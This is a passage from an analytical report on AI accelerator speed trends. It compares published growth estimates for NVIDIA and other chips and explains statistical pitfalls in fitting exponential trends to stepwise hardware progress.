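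The fitted growth rate of 68.7% a year is higher than the average rate either before or after the change of circuits, by this report's own calculation. NVIDIA's C870 of 2007 ran at 0.35 TFLOP/s and its M60 board of 2015 at 9.6, so speed grew by 51% a year. The change of circuits came in the next two years, when speed rose 13-fold to the V100's 125 TFLOP/s. Speed then grew by 44% a year from the V100 to the B300, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list at 2,250 TFLOP/s.

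Most of the 13-fold rise from the M60 to the V100 came from changing to 16-bit tensor cores, which contributed a factor of 7.8. On ordinary 32-bit cores, the V100 is only about 1.7 times as fast as the M60.

The date of the switch to tensor cores also affects the fitted slope, because least squares gives more weight to growth near the middle of a record than near its ends. A single jump of height h halfway through a record of L years adds 1.5h/L to the fitted slope but only h/L to the true average growth rate. The switch came about halfway between 2007 and 2025. Comparing only the first and last chips gives growth of 63% a year, about six percentage points less than the fitted line.

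Epoch AI's 16-bit column covers a single number format but mixes speeds on ordinary cores with speeds on tensor cores. It lists the V100 at 31 TFLOP/s, the A100 at 78 and the H100 at 130, all on ordinary cores, but the B200 at 2,200 on tensor cores. The column therefore rises 17-fold from the H100 to the B200, while the like-for-like increase is 2.3-fold. The column also understates Intel's Gaudi 3, from 2024, which it lists at 29 TFLOP/s although the chip's matrix circuits reach 1,700.

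A line refitted for this report to the 84 chips in the mixed column rises by 36% a year, the same as the published figure, so the published trend very probably uses that column. Dropping the two Blackwell entries lowers the growth rate to 31%. A separate column in the same data lists only speeds on tensor cores or other makers' equivalents, and a line through its 59 chips rises by 33% a year. The mixing therefore explains very little of the disagreement with Del Sozzo and colleagues.

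### Which chips count

The selection of chips explains more of the gap between the trend line and the leading chips. Epoch AI's 16-bit column includes gaming cards such as the 2023 GeForce RTX 4070, which at 29 TFLOP/s is slightly slower than the 2017 V100 running on its ordinary cores. It also lists each version of a chip separately, so the V100 counts ten times and the B200 once. The refitted line passes through about 180 TFLOP/s in March 2024, when NVIDIA announced the B200, which is about 12 times as fast. A forecaster might use the slope of such a line, but its level describes a typical chip on the list, not the one a leading AI company would buy.

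Two further calculations, also original, account for the gap between the two studies. Keeping only NVIDIA's best chip of each year from 2017 to 2025, all measured on tensor cores, raises the fitted rate from 33% to 53%. This is higher than the 44% given above, which uses only the first and last chips, because the record begins and ends with flat years. Extending the series back to 2007, so that it includes earlier chips measured on ordinary cores, raises the rate to 69%. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of chips accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between 33% and 69%, and the longer, joined series accounts for the rest.

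Limiting the regression to the best chips does not always raise the estimated rate of improvement so much. Within NVIDIA's data-centre range, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rates for the top chips and for all 102 chips differed by only 6.4 percentage points. In Epoch AI's early study, the leading GPUs improved more slowly than the rest.

Del Sozzo and colleagues prefer their own method because, they argue, samples like Epoch AI's give too much weight to chips that hardly anyone uses, whereas NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the standard equipment for AI. They also object to separating tensor cores from ordinary ones, because both take up space on the same chip and NVIDIA can shrink one to enlarge the other, as it did when it cut 64-bit arithmetic in the B300. They similarly criticise a study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, which found growth of only 23% a year. That study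 used 32-bit speeds for GPUs of every class, including those in laptops, and left out tensor cores.

The second argument is strong when applied to the past. An AI company that replaced its M60s with V100s could do its matrix arithmetic on tensor cores, so the speedup was real, and a series that omits it understates how much performance rose.

The fitted trend is weaker as a guide to the future. NVIDIA can introduce tensor cores only once, and extending a line fitted across their introduction assumes that similar gains will continue indefinitely. Del Sozzo and colleagues partly address this objection in a footnote, explaining that they use 32-bit speeds for the older chips because those chips could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic, and that they do not assume number formats will keep shrinking. This justifies their choice of data but not extrapolating the slope, and they doubt that the trends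 will continue at these rates.

There is also a case for including other makers. By Epoch AI's count, NVIDIA had supplied a little over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, which leaves up to a third to Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others. A forecast of the world's computing power should include their chips, preferably weighted by sales. A regression that weights every datasheet equally does not account for sales, whichever chips it covers.

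The gain from tensor cores has grown since 2017, which complicates the idea that it was a one-off. In Epoch AI's data, the ratio of 16-bit tensor speed to ordinary 32-bit speed is about 8 for the V100, 16 for the A100, 15 for the H100 and 36 for the B200. NVIDIA has kept moving resources towards the tensor cores. The 2023 study was based on the trend in ordinary 32-bit speed, which would have missed most of the progress that mattered to AI since then.

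### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives the highest rates. It holds that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Huang's law has no settled rate. In its early study, Epoch AI examined a version with a 25-fold gain every five years, or 90% a year, and found it strongly overstated for GPUs in general.

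Huang presented a faster version, a thousandfold gain in eight years, at the Computex trade show in 2024. The comparison runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this to 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. They object that the comparison uses five GPUs and always takes the lowest precision each chip supports, so the P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity.

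The thousandfold gain separates into three parts, by an original calculation:

- Going from 16 bits to 4 gives a factor of 4, and sparsity gives another 2, for a total of 8.
- Going from the P100's ordinary cores to the V100's tensor cores gives a factor of 6.6.
- Dense 16-bit tensor speed then rose from 125 to 2,500 TFLOP/s by 2024, in the faster rack configuration, which is a factor of 20.

Only the last part is growth in the same kind of arithmetic on the same kind of circuit. It comes to 53% a year from 2017 to 2024, the same as the fitted rate for NVIDIA's best chips since 2017. In Dally's breakdown of an earlier thousandfold gain, number formats and sparsity likewise account for half the growth on a log scale.

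Huang's law has some merit as a description of the past, since a company that runs its models at 4 bits and can arrange its data to suit the sparsity feature may get much of the advertised speedup. But part of that speedup came from halving the number of bits per number twice in eight years, and two more halvings would leave only one bit. The law is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, even if every figure in it is accurate.

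### The effect on a five-year forecast

If performance grows 36% a year from the B200's 2,250 TFLOP/s, it will reach about 10,500 TFLOP/s after five years. At 68.7% a year, it will reach about 30,700 TFLOP/s, or 2.9 times as much.

If performance rises in regular 2.5-fold steps, ignoring the steps causes an error of at most a factor of 1.58, and that error does not grow. Forecasts based on the different growth-rate estimates differ by more than that after slightly more than two years, and the gap keeps widening. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the choice of chips and formats before the shape of the curve, unless the forecast is for the next year or two.

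The record since 2017 suggests that the dense 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's leading chip grows about 50% a year, or 7.6-fold over five years. Epoch AI's published rate looks too low for this measure because its sample includes many lesser chips, and the other published rate looks too high because it includes the switch to tensor cores. The 50% estimate rests on only three real steps in eight years. One more step of the same size would raise it to about 68%, and one fewer would lower it to about 34%, a range nearly as wide as the gap between the two published rates.

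### The fastest chip from any maker

Some forecasts concern the best chip on the market rather than NVIDIA's best, and Epoch AI's data can be used to track that record. The table uses dense 16-bit speeds on tensor cores or their equivalents and omits the slightly faster late version of the V100. The steps and waits are original calculations.

| Chip | Maker | Release date | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Step | Wait |
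|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | NVIDIA | June 2017 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | NVIDIA | May 2020 | 312 | 2.5× | 2.9 years |
| MI250X | AMD | November 2021 | about 380 | 1.2× | 1.5 years |
| H100 | NVIDIA | September 2022 | 989 | 2.6× | 0.9 years |
| MI300X | AMD | December 2023 | about 1,300 | 1.3× | 1.2 years |
| B200 | NVIDIA | March 2024 | about 2,250 | 1.7× | 0.3 years |

Between the A100 and the H100, the best performance on the market rose 1.2-fold and then 2.6-fold, rather than 3.2-fold in one jump. The MI300X likewise splits the 2.3-fold jump from the H100 to the B200 into two steps. The wait between the MI300X and the B200 is about a year if it is counted to NVIDIA's first quarter of Blackwell sales instead of the announcement.

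The list could include two more chips from the data. Tesla's D1, from August 2021, was slightly faster than the A100, and the BR100 from the Chinese company Biren, dated August 2022, was about as fast as the H100. Including them would add one small step and move the 2.6-fold jump a month earlier.

Including more makers smooths the staircase but doesn't change its average slope, since it starts with the V100 and ends with the B200 in either case. The smoother record also describes fewer buyers, because a company that has written its programs for NVIDIA's chips still depends on NVIDIA's larger steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 16 bits, and they consider such margins too thin to draw many customers away from NVIDIA's software.

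### Whether the studies test the exponential form

None of these regressions tests whether growth is exponential. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a two-parameter exponential equation, and Epoch AI likewise reports a single rate for each trend. The confidence intervals show how precisely the data determine the growth rate if the exponential model is right, but they can be calculated even if it is wrong.

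Del Sozzo and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in log speed that the line accounts for. It is 0.98 for the top chips and 0.91 for all 102, compared with 0.43 for the refitted line through Epoch AI's mixed column. These values mainly reflect how similar the chips in each sample are. The top-chip series includes a 13-fold rise in two years, so R² can be high despite large departures from steady growth.

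Researchers do test for breaks in other AI trends. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems judge research experiments, uses a Chow scan, which splits the data at each possible date, fits one line before the split and another after it, and checks whether the two lines fit much better than one. The scan found a change of trend in December 2025 on one of the benchmark's measures but no significant change on another. The datasheet studies include no comparable test. A Chow scan could probably detect the arrival of tensor cores, but testing for a full staircase would require comparing the line with a model that has a level for every generation.

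The closest thing to a test of whether the trend is exponential is Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips, on average, in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so that doubling speed by halving precision would not count as an improvement, and weighted chips by sales. An exponential fit gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

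Growth was far from steady around the 49% average. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The jump between generations is visible even after averaging over 24 kinds of chip from several makers, because so much of the money went to one company's newest generation. It is less abrupt than it would otherwise be because buyers switched gradually, and were still spending more on Hopper chips than on Blackwell at the end of 2024. The data show that growth can depart from an exponential trend for more than a year at a time. But three years cover only one such changeover, which is too few to show whether 49% is a lasting average.

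## A direct check on the chips used to train frontier models

A regression on datasheets gives a chip used to train dozens of well-known models the same weight as one used to train none. In records of training runs, each chip counts once for every model trained on it. Epoch AI used such records to split the growth of training compute into chip speed, number of chips and training time, then checked whether the steps between hardware generations affected its result for chip speed. The check supports the exponential as a measure of average growth, but it does not test whether the exponential gives chip speed accurately at a given date.

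### How Epoch AI split the growth of compute

Epoch AI started from its database of notable models and removed those made by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. It then kept models published in 2018 or later that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. This left 63 frontier models. The trend in chip speed uses only the models whose training chips are known, and excludes two that are linked to more than one type of chip.

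The starting year comes from an earlier study. Epoch AI found that compute growth at the frontier slowed to 4.2x a year in about 2018. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the growth rate to 3.3x a year.

Because a chip has a different peak speed in each number format, Epoch AI also needed to choose a speed for each model. It used the first of these rules that applied:

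1. If the paper or code shows which format the developers used, take the chip's peak speed in that format.
2. If not, and the chip has tensor cores that speed up 16-bit training, take their 16-bit speed.
3. If the chip has no tensor cores but still gains from 16-bit arithmetic, and the model came out after 22 June 2017, take the ordinary 16-bit speed.
4. In all other cases, take the 32-bit speed.

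The date in the third rule marks the V100's release and a software update that made 16-bit training possible on the older P100.

Epoch AI then fitted an exponential to each factor. To estimate the uncertainty, it drew 500 bootstrap resamples of the models and refitted the trends to each. A resample is as large as the original set but can repeat some models and omit others. The table gives the resulting growth factors per year. The last column is this report's own calculation, the logarithm of each median divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

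| Quantity | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Share of growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.58 | 4.27 | 4.93 | – |
| Training compute | 3.74 | 4.17 | 4.62 | – |

Multiplying the three medians gives only 3.65, because each factor is missing for a different set of models. For the fourth row, Epoch AI therefore took the models with data on all three factors, multiplied the factors for each model, and fitted a trend to the products. This trend does not differ significantly from the growth of training compute (the 90% interval for the difference is −0.4 to 0.7).

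This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from the chips used to train them. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from its database, bases the estimate for xAI's Grok 3 partly on how long a cluster of 100,000 H100s spent training it. For such models, the product and the total are bound to be similar.

Chip speed in these training runs grew more slowly than the speed of NVIDIA's leading chip, which rose roughly 50% a year. Longer delays in adopting new chips explain part of the difference. In Epoch AI's record of the chips used to train notable models, the V100 first appears seven months after its release, the A100 after 11 months and the H100 after 14. Speed rose 7.9-fold from the V100 to the H100. By this report's own calculation, that is 48% a year between release dates but 43% a year between first appearances.

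### The split between individual models

Comparing individual models shows why Epoch AI needed to average over many of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (March 2023) on 25,000 chips with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that xAI trained Grok 3 (February 2025) on 80,000 chips with 3.5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 was trained on A100s and Grok 3 on H100s. Compute therefore rose 16.7-fold. Faster chips contributed a factor of 3.2, additional chips another 3.2, and longer training and changes in utilisation the remaining 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, chip speed accounts for 41% of the growth.

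The result is very different when the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. That model was also trained on H100s, so chip speed contributed nothing to the ninefold growth in compute between it and Grok 3 seven months later. The contribution of chip speed between any two models depends on whether a new chip generation came into use between them, and the 27% in the table is an average over periods with and without a new generation.

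### The piecewise-constant check

Epoch AI found the exponential assumption "more questionable" for chip speed, so it compared the slope of its exponential fit with the annualised growth between the start and end points of its piecewise-constant model. The two did not differ significantly (p = 0.79).

A p-value of 0.79 means that if the two rates were really equal, there would be a 79% chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one. It does not mean that the rates have a 79% chance of being equal. Both rates also come from the same models, so they would tend to be similar even if one of the curves described the data badly.

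The check only compares two estimates of an average growth rate, so it cannot show that the exponential fits the data as well as the steps do.

A simplified reconstruction, calculated here for illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose frontier models came out at a steady rate from the start of 2018 to the end of 2024, and developers trained all of them on V100s until April 2021, on A100s until November 2023 and on H100s after that. The switches happen on the dates when the A100 and H100 first appear in Epoch AI's record. A least-squares line through the chips' speeds rises by a factor of 1.39 a year, close to Epoch AI's 1.41. The increase from the V100's 125 TFLOP/s to the H100's 989 over seven years averages a factor of 1.34 a year.

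The two growth rates are similar, but comparing them doesn't reveal how differently the two curves fit. A piecewise-constant model with two breakpoints matches this idealised record exactly. The exponential trend line is at about 530 TFLOP/s when the H100 arrives, which is too low by a factor of 1.9.

Epoch AI's description omits the number and placement of breakpoints, both of which affect the result. In the reconstruction, a model with a single breakpoint fits best with the break in April 2021. This gives annualised growth of only 1.20, because the second level averages the A100 and H100 periods together. Growth also depends on the dates used for annualising. With two breakpoints, it is 1.54 instead of 1.34 when measured from the middle of the first level to the middle of the last. A p-value of 0.79 is therefore hard to interpret without these settings.

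The real record is also less regular than the reconstruction. Developers were still publishing notable models trained on V100s in December 2023, three and a half years after the A100's release, and Google trained its models on its own TPUs, which follow a different release schedule. Because old and new chips overlap, the average speed of the chips in use rises less abruptly than the speed of the best chip on sale. A smooth curve is therefore more reasonable for training runs than for datasheets, although only a direct comparison of the fits could show by how much.

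Epoch AI made that kind of comparison in its earlier study of total compute. It fitted a simple exponential, one whose growth rate changes once, one with a sudden jump, and a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. It compared them by their errors on data left out of the fit and by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for curves that fit closely with few parameters. For frontier models without the two AlphaGo systems, allowing one change in growth rate lowered the BIC from 222 to 202 and was preferred in every bootstrap resample, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51. Epoch AI reports no equivalent scores for chip speed.

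### Many models, few chips

The interval of 1.36 to 1.48 for chip speed probably understates the uncertainty, because many models share the same few chips. By August 2025, Epoch AI's record listed 85 notable models trained on the A100, 68 on the V100, 44 on the TPU v3, 26 on the TPU v4 and 24 on the H100. Two models trained on A100s provide two separate data points on cluster size and training time, but only one on chip speed.

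Bootstrapping by model treats models that used the same chip as separate evidence for all three factors. Nearly every resample contains the same main chips with the same speeds, so the fitted slope changes little between resamples. The method captures uncertainty about which models happened to use which chip, but not about how large the next step in chip speed might have been or when it might have come.

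Leaving out whole generations shows more clearly how much the rate depends on each. In the simplified reconstruction, removing the models trained on V100s raises annual growth from 1.39 to 1.48, and removing those trained on A100s raises it to 1.45. Removing those trained on H100s lowers it to 1.26, well below Epoch AI's interval. The slope therefore depends heavily on the recent step to the H100, although these are original calculations and three generations are too few for a reliable interval.

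Missing data make the sample smaller still. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models, those whose developers do not release the trained model. *Compute-intensive models*, in a version with entries up to February 2025, lists a chip for seven of its 15 largest models. Four of the seven used the H100, two the TPU v4 and one the A100. The table lists no chip for any of the Anthropic models among the 15, so the trend is based only on developers who disclose their hardware or whose hardware outsiders can infer. If the other developers adopted new chips earlier or later, the estimate would not reflect that.

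### The effect of number formats

When a model's training format is unknown, Epoch AI's rule never assumes 8-bit training. That was safe for the V100 and A100, which lack FP8 circuits. But if a developer trained on H100s in FP8 without disclosing it, the rule gives only half the chip's relevant peak speed. Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to lower-precision formats.

The possible error is moderate. If every H100 run in the reconstruction had used 8 bits, annual growth would be 1.50 instead of 1.39. The true effect must be smaller, because some developers trained at 16 bits and Epoch AI uses the correct speed when it knows the format.

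The rule can also overstate the speed of early runs. It assumes that developers used the V100's tensor cores unless there is evidence otherwise, but some may have kept training in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about eight times slower on that chip. If a quarter of the 2018 runs in the reconstruction had done so, annual growth would be about 1.47. Both errors make chip speed appear to grow more slowly than it did.

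These errors don't necessarily affect the estimate of total compute. If a run's compute is known from the size of the model and its training data, recording half the chip's true peak speed doubles the calculated utilisation. Growth in chip speed is then counted as growth in utilisation.

### Starting in 2017

Epoch AI also repeated its analysis with different starting years and found similar results for most quantities. The largest change was in chip speed, which grew by 1.6x a year when the data began in 2017, compared with 1.4x when it began in 2018.

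One extra jump in chip speed could explain the difference. The V100 first appears in Epoch AI's record in January 2018, so starting a year earlier adds models trained on older and much slower chips. The V100 was 6.6 times as fast as the P100 and nearly 16 times as fast as NVIDIA's K80 of 2014. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists the K80 at 8 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

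The table tests this explanation by adding 2017 to the simplified reconstruction. Each row uses a different assumption about that year's chips. All the growth rates are original calculations.

| First year | Chips assumed for 2017 | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 1.39× |
| 2017 | V100, so no extra jump | 1.32× |
| 2017 | P100 at 16 bits | 1.53× |
| 2017 | P100 at 32 bits until 22 June, then at 16 bits | 1.58× |
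| 2017 | K80 at 32 bits | 1.65× |

Without the extra jump, adding a year would have lowered the growth rate, because it would only have lengthened the flat period at the start. With the jump, the rate rises to between 1.53 and 1.65, a range that includes Epoch AI's 1.6. The fourth row follows Epoch AI's format rule, which doubles the P100's counted speed in mid-2017 even though the chip didn't change.

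The claim that the V100 caused the change is still an inference. Epoch AI's record shows only one notable model trained on a P100 in 2017, and Google had its own TPU v2 by then. Cottier and colleagues put the TPU v2 at 9% of the H100's speed, or about 89 TFLOP/s. If developers had trained all the 2017 frontier models on that chip, the jump would nearly disappear and the fitted rate would be 1.35. The V100 explanation therefore holds only if most of the added models were trained on older GPUs, which a list of their chips would confirm or rule out.

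If the inference is right, the 1.6x rate includes the one-time introduction of tensor cores, while the 1.4x rate mostly describes progress after developers had them. The 1.4x rate, from the later starting year, is the better guide to recent growth, but adding one year changes the rate too much to treat it as constant.

### Why the average is enough for a decomposition

Epoch AI wanted to find out how much each factor contributed to the growth of compute over several years, so it needed only average rates. The timing of each step doesn't matter, because an increase in chip speed multiplies the total by the same amount whether it comes gradually or all at once. Even if Epoch AI had preferred the piecewise-constant model, it would still have needed to convert the result to an annual rate to compare it with the other two factors.

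The choice of curve has little effect on the answer. With the other two growth rates held fixed, chip speed's share of the growth would fall from 27% to 24% if speed grew by 1.34x a year, the stepped rate in the reconstruction, instead of 1.41x. At the 1.6x rate from 2017, the share would be 33%. The number of chips remains the largest contributor in every case. It was also the largest when Epoch AI kept only the top five models at each release instead of the top ten, which raised its share from 40% to 48%.

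Cottier and colleagues use a smooth trend for a similar purpose, estimating the cost of training runs. They assume that a chip loses value continuously as newer hardware improves, though they note that real progress comes in increments. In their model, performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.38 each year. Varying that factor from about 1.26 to 1.51 changed their cost estimates by 10% to 15% on average and did not significantly change the growth rate of costs. Large errors in a chip's value on a particular date can have little effect on a calculation that covers many training runs over eight years.

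The decomposition is also useful because its three factors face different limits. For example, developers can't keep lengthening their training runs indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training, and expects that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. That conclusion depends on each factor's average contribution, which the exponential fits measure reasonably well. It is harder to use the same rates to predict when compute will reach a particular level, because the date may depend on when the next chip arrives.

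## What goodness of fit can show with a handful of generations

A high R² is weak evidence that chip speed grows smoothly, because a straight line also accounts for nearly all the variation in a perfect staircase. The formulas and worked examples below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### A straight line through perfect steps

Suppose a maker's leading chip passes through m levels of speed, each lasting T years. Each jump multiplies the speed by k, which adds a = ln k to its natural logarithm. An observer records the speed at evenly spaced moments over the whole mT years. The true growth rate is a/T per year.

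Number the levels j = 0, 1, …, m − 1. An observation at time t = jT + u then has log speed ja, where u is the time since the last release and takes every value from 0 to T equally often. The variance of j is (m² − 1)/12, the variance of u is T²/12, and the two are unrelated. It follows that:

- the variance of log speed is a²(m² − 1)/12
- the variance of time is T²(m² − 1)/12 + T²/12, or m²T²/12
- the covariance of the two is aT(m² − 1)/12

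The least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance of time, and R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

slope = (a/T)(1 − 1/m²)

R² = 1 − 1/m²

NVIDIA's record is close to a 2.5-fold jump in performance every 2.5 years. With those values, a is ln 2.5, or 0.916, and the true rate is 0.367 a year, which is 44.3% annual growth. With three levels, the fitted slope is 8/9 of the true rate, or 0.326, which is 38.5% a year. Growth from the first level to the last is lower still, at two-thirds of the true rate, because the record contains two jumps but lasts for three waits (2a over 3T). For m levels, this fraction is 1 − 1/m.

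| Levels | R² | Growth from the fitted line | Growth from first to last level | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 38.5% | 27.7% | 44.3% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 42.2% | 34.1% | 44.3% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 43.7% | 39.1% | 44.3% |

Speed in this example rises on only four days, giving five levels, yet an exponential trend fits it with an R² of 0.96. With seven levels, R² would be 0.98, the value that Del Sozzo and colleagues reported for NVIDIA's top chips.

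If speed really grew along a smooth exponential, and a researcher fitted a staircase of m equal periods to it, R² would again be 1 − 1/m². With five periods, R² is 96% whether the data follow the staircase or the exponential, so R² alone can't show which of the two produced them.

The fitted line estimates the average growth rate fairly well. With five performance levels, its estimate is 4% too low on the logarithmic scale, and the shortfall shrinks quickly with more levels. The rate calculated from only the first and last levels improves more slowly and is still 10% too low with ten levels. A researcher can remove the bias in that rate by measuring from one release to another, so that the period includes as many waits between releases as jumps in performance.

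### How sampling hides the steps

Now suppose the observer records each chip once, on its release date. The observations fall at times 0, T, 2T and so on, with log speeds of 0, a, 2a and so on. These points lie on a straight line with slope a/T, so R² is 1, the estimated growth rate is exactly right, and a plot of the data shows no steps.

With q evenly spaced observations per level, starting on the release date, both R² and the ratio of the fitted slope to the true rate equal

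(m² − 1)/(m² − 1/q²)

If performance rises in five equal steps on a log scale and the observations are evenly spaced in time, an exponential trend fits with an R² of 1 with one observation per level, 0.970 with two and 0.962 with four. R² barely changes, even though a plot with four observations per level clearly shows the flat periods.

Datasheet regressions are close to the first case, because they usually include each chip once, at its release. Records of training runs are closer to the second, because they include a chip again for every model that developers train on it. Sampling once per release works well for estimating the average rate, but it discards the information needed to judge when speed rose, so a straight row of points in a datasheet plot is no evidence that speed rose between releases.

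### Errors that persist from one observation to the next

The usual formula for a slope's standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, assumes that each observation's distance from the trend line is independent of the others. When performance rises in steps, observations drift steadily from half a step above the line to half a step below it between jumps. Because of this pattern, called serial correlation, two observations a week apart nearly always miss the line by almost the same amount, so the second adds almost no information.

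For n evenly spaced observations of the ideal staircase, with many per level, the usual formula gives a standard error of about

slope/√((m² − 1)(n − 2))

The formula treats every additional observation as new evidence, so recording the same chips' speeds more often narrows the interval without making the estimate more accurate. With 100 observations of five chips, the 95% interval for yearly growth runs from about 40% to 44%. With 1,000 observations of the same five chips, it narrows to 41.5% to 42.8%, which excludes the true 44.3%.

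Serial correlation can also make a regression show a trend where there is none. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the last one plus a random change. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang regressed random walks with no trend on time and obtained R² values of around 0.44, regardless of the length of the series. Conventional tests were also strongly biased towards detecting a trend. Chips have clearly become faster, but a moderate R² is weak evidence of a trend when errors accumulate.

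Forecasts also depend on whether errors accumulate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast two versions of exponential growth. In the first, performance returns to a fixed trend line after a surprise. In the second, a random walk with drift, log performance changes each year by an average amount plus a random amount, so a bad year lowers the whole future path. Without noise, both give a straight line on a log scale. With noise, forecast errors in the second version grow with time even if the forecaster knows the average growth rate exactly.

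Tests exist for telling the two apart, but Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series much too short for these tests. Their series often had only 15 or 20 points, and NVIDIA's record from the V100 to the B200 is even shorter, with three steps.

### Many observations of one chip

Training-run data add a related problem, because many models share one chip and therefore one speed. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a simple measure of the damage, the Moulton factor. If each cluster has M observations whose contributions to the estimate have correlation ρ, the true variance of the slope is

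1 + (M − 1)ρ

times what the usual formula gives. Suppose developers train 20 models on each chip, and the only uncertainty is how large a gain each generation happened to bring. All 20 models share that gain, so ρ is 1 and the true variance is 20 times as large. The standard error is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

One remedy is to resample whole chips instead of individual models. Each time the bootstrap draws a chip, it takes all the models trained on it. MacKinnon and colleagues call this the pairs cluster bootstrap. For regressions, they usually recommend a variant, the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomises the errors. They warn that methods for clustered data can be unreliable in finite samples, with tests that reject true null hypotheses far too often.

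Three chips are too few for resampling by chip to work. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three chips with replacement:

| Chips in the resample | Share of resamples | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, three times | 11% | 0% |
| Two chips from neighbouring generations | 44% | 31% |
| All three chips | 22% | 39% |
| Only the oldest and newest chips | 22% | 40% |

The growth rates use the ideal staircase with three levels. Resampling by chip would give an interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the kind Epoch AI reports, of 0% to 40%, which is very wide and still misses the true 44%. Two steps contain very little information about the next one, however a researcher resamples them.

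### Testing for equivalence

A study that finds no significant difference between the exponential and the staircase may simply have too little data to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a high p-value can mean that the true difference is negligible, or that small samples or noisy data hide a meaningful one. Its example of the second case compares heart rates in two small groups. The p-value is 0.28, but the data cannot rule out a difference of more than three beats a minute.

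An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference lies above the margin and one of the hypothesis that it lies below the negative margin. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can call the quantities equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins.

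Drug regulators use this method to approve copies of existing medicines. They require the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' measurements to fall between 0.80 and 1.25, according to Tomek and colleagues. A forecaster could similarly require two growth rates to give five-year forecasts whose ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, so the yearly log growth rates would have to agree within 0.223/5, or about 0.045.

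A p-value alone cannot show whether two rates meet this standard. A p-value of 0.79, such as Epoch AI's for its two growth rates, means the observed difference is about 0.27 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.01, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.014 to 0.019, and the rates are equivalent. With the same p-value but a standard error of 0.10, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.19, and the five-year forecasts could differ by a factor of 2.6.

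For a perfect staircase, the hypothesis of equal rates can be false by construction. If the first-to-last rate is calculated over the whole window, the fitted slope is 1 + 1/m times that rate, where m is the number of levels. With the steps and waits used above, the gap for five levels is 0.059 a year, which exceeds the margin of 0.045. The gap falls within the margin only with at least eight levels. A non-significant result from a short record would then mean that the test was too weak to detect the difference.

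Narrow margins also need a lot of data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates the sample needed for an 80% chance of establishing that two groups' averages are equivalent when they are in fact equal. A margin of half a standard deviation requires 70 observations in each group, and a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,713. The observations must be independent, so a new model trained on an old chip hardly counts as another one. Lakens notes that a study can also end undetermined, with neither a significant difference nor equivalence. A test on a few chip generations would most likely end this way.

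### Penalties for additional breakpoints

A more direct approach is to compare how well the curves fit after allowing for their flexibility. A five-level staircase has five speeds and four breakpoints to fit, which is seven more numbers than an exponential has. Those extra numbers would reduce the errors somewhat even if performance didn't really rise in steps.

Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, and S is the sum of squared errors over n observations, the score is

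n log(S/n) + penalty

and the model with the lowest score is preferred. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) normally adds 2 for each fitted number. The BIC, which Epoch AI used in its study of total compute, adds log n, which is larger once there are eight or more observations.

AIC estimates which model will come closest to the true process, while BIC is designed to pick the true model from the candidates, so they can select different models without either being wrong.

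The usual AIC penalty of 2 per parameter is too small for a jump whose date is estimated from the data. A search over all possible dates will find the one where random noise looks most like a jump, so estimating the date improves the fit by chance more than estimating an ordinary parameter does. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, derive a penalty of 6 for each breakpoint where the curve jumps. The penalty remains 2 where the curve changes slope without jumping.

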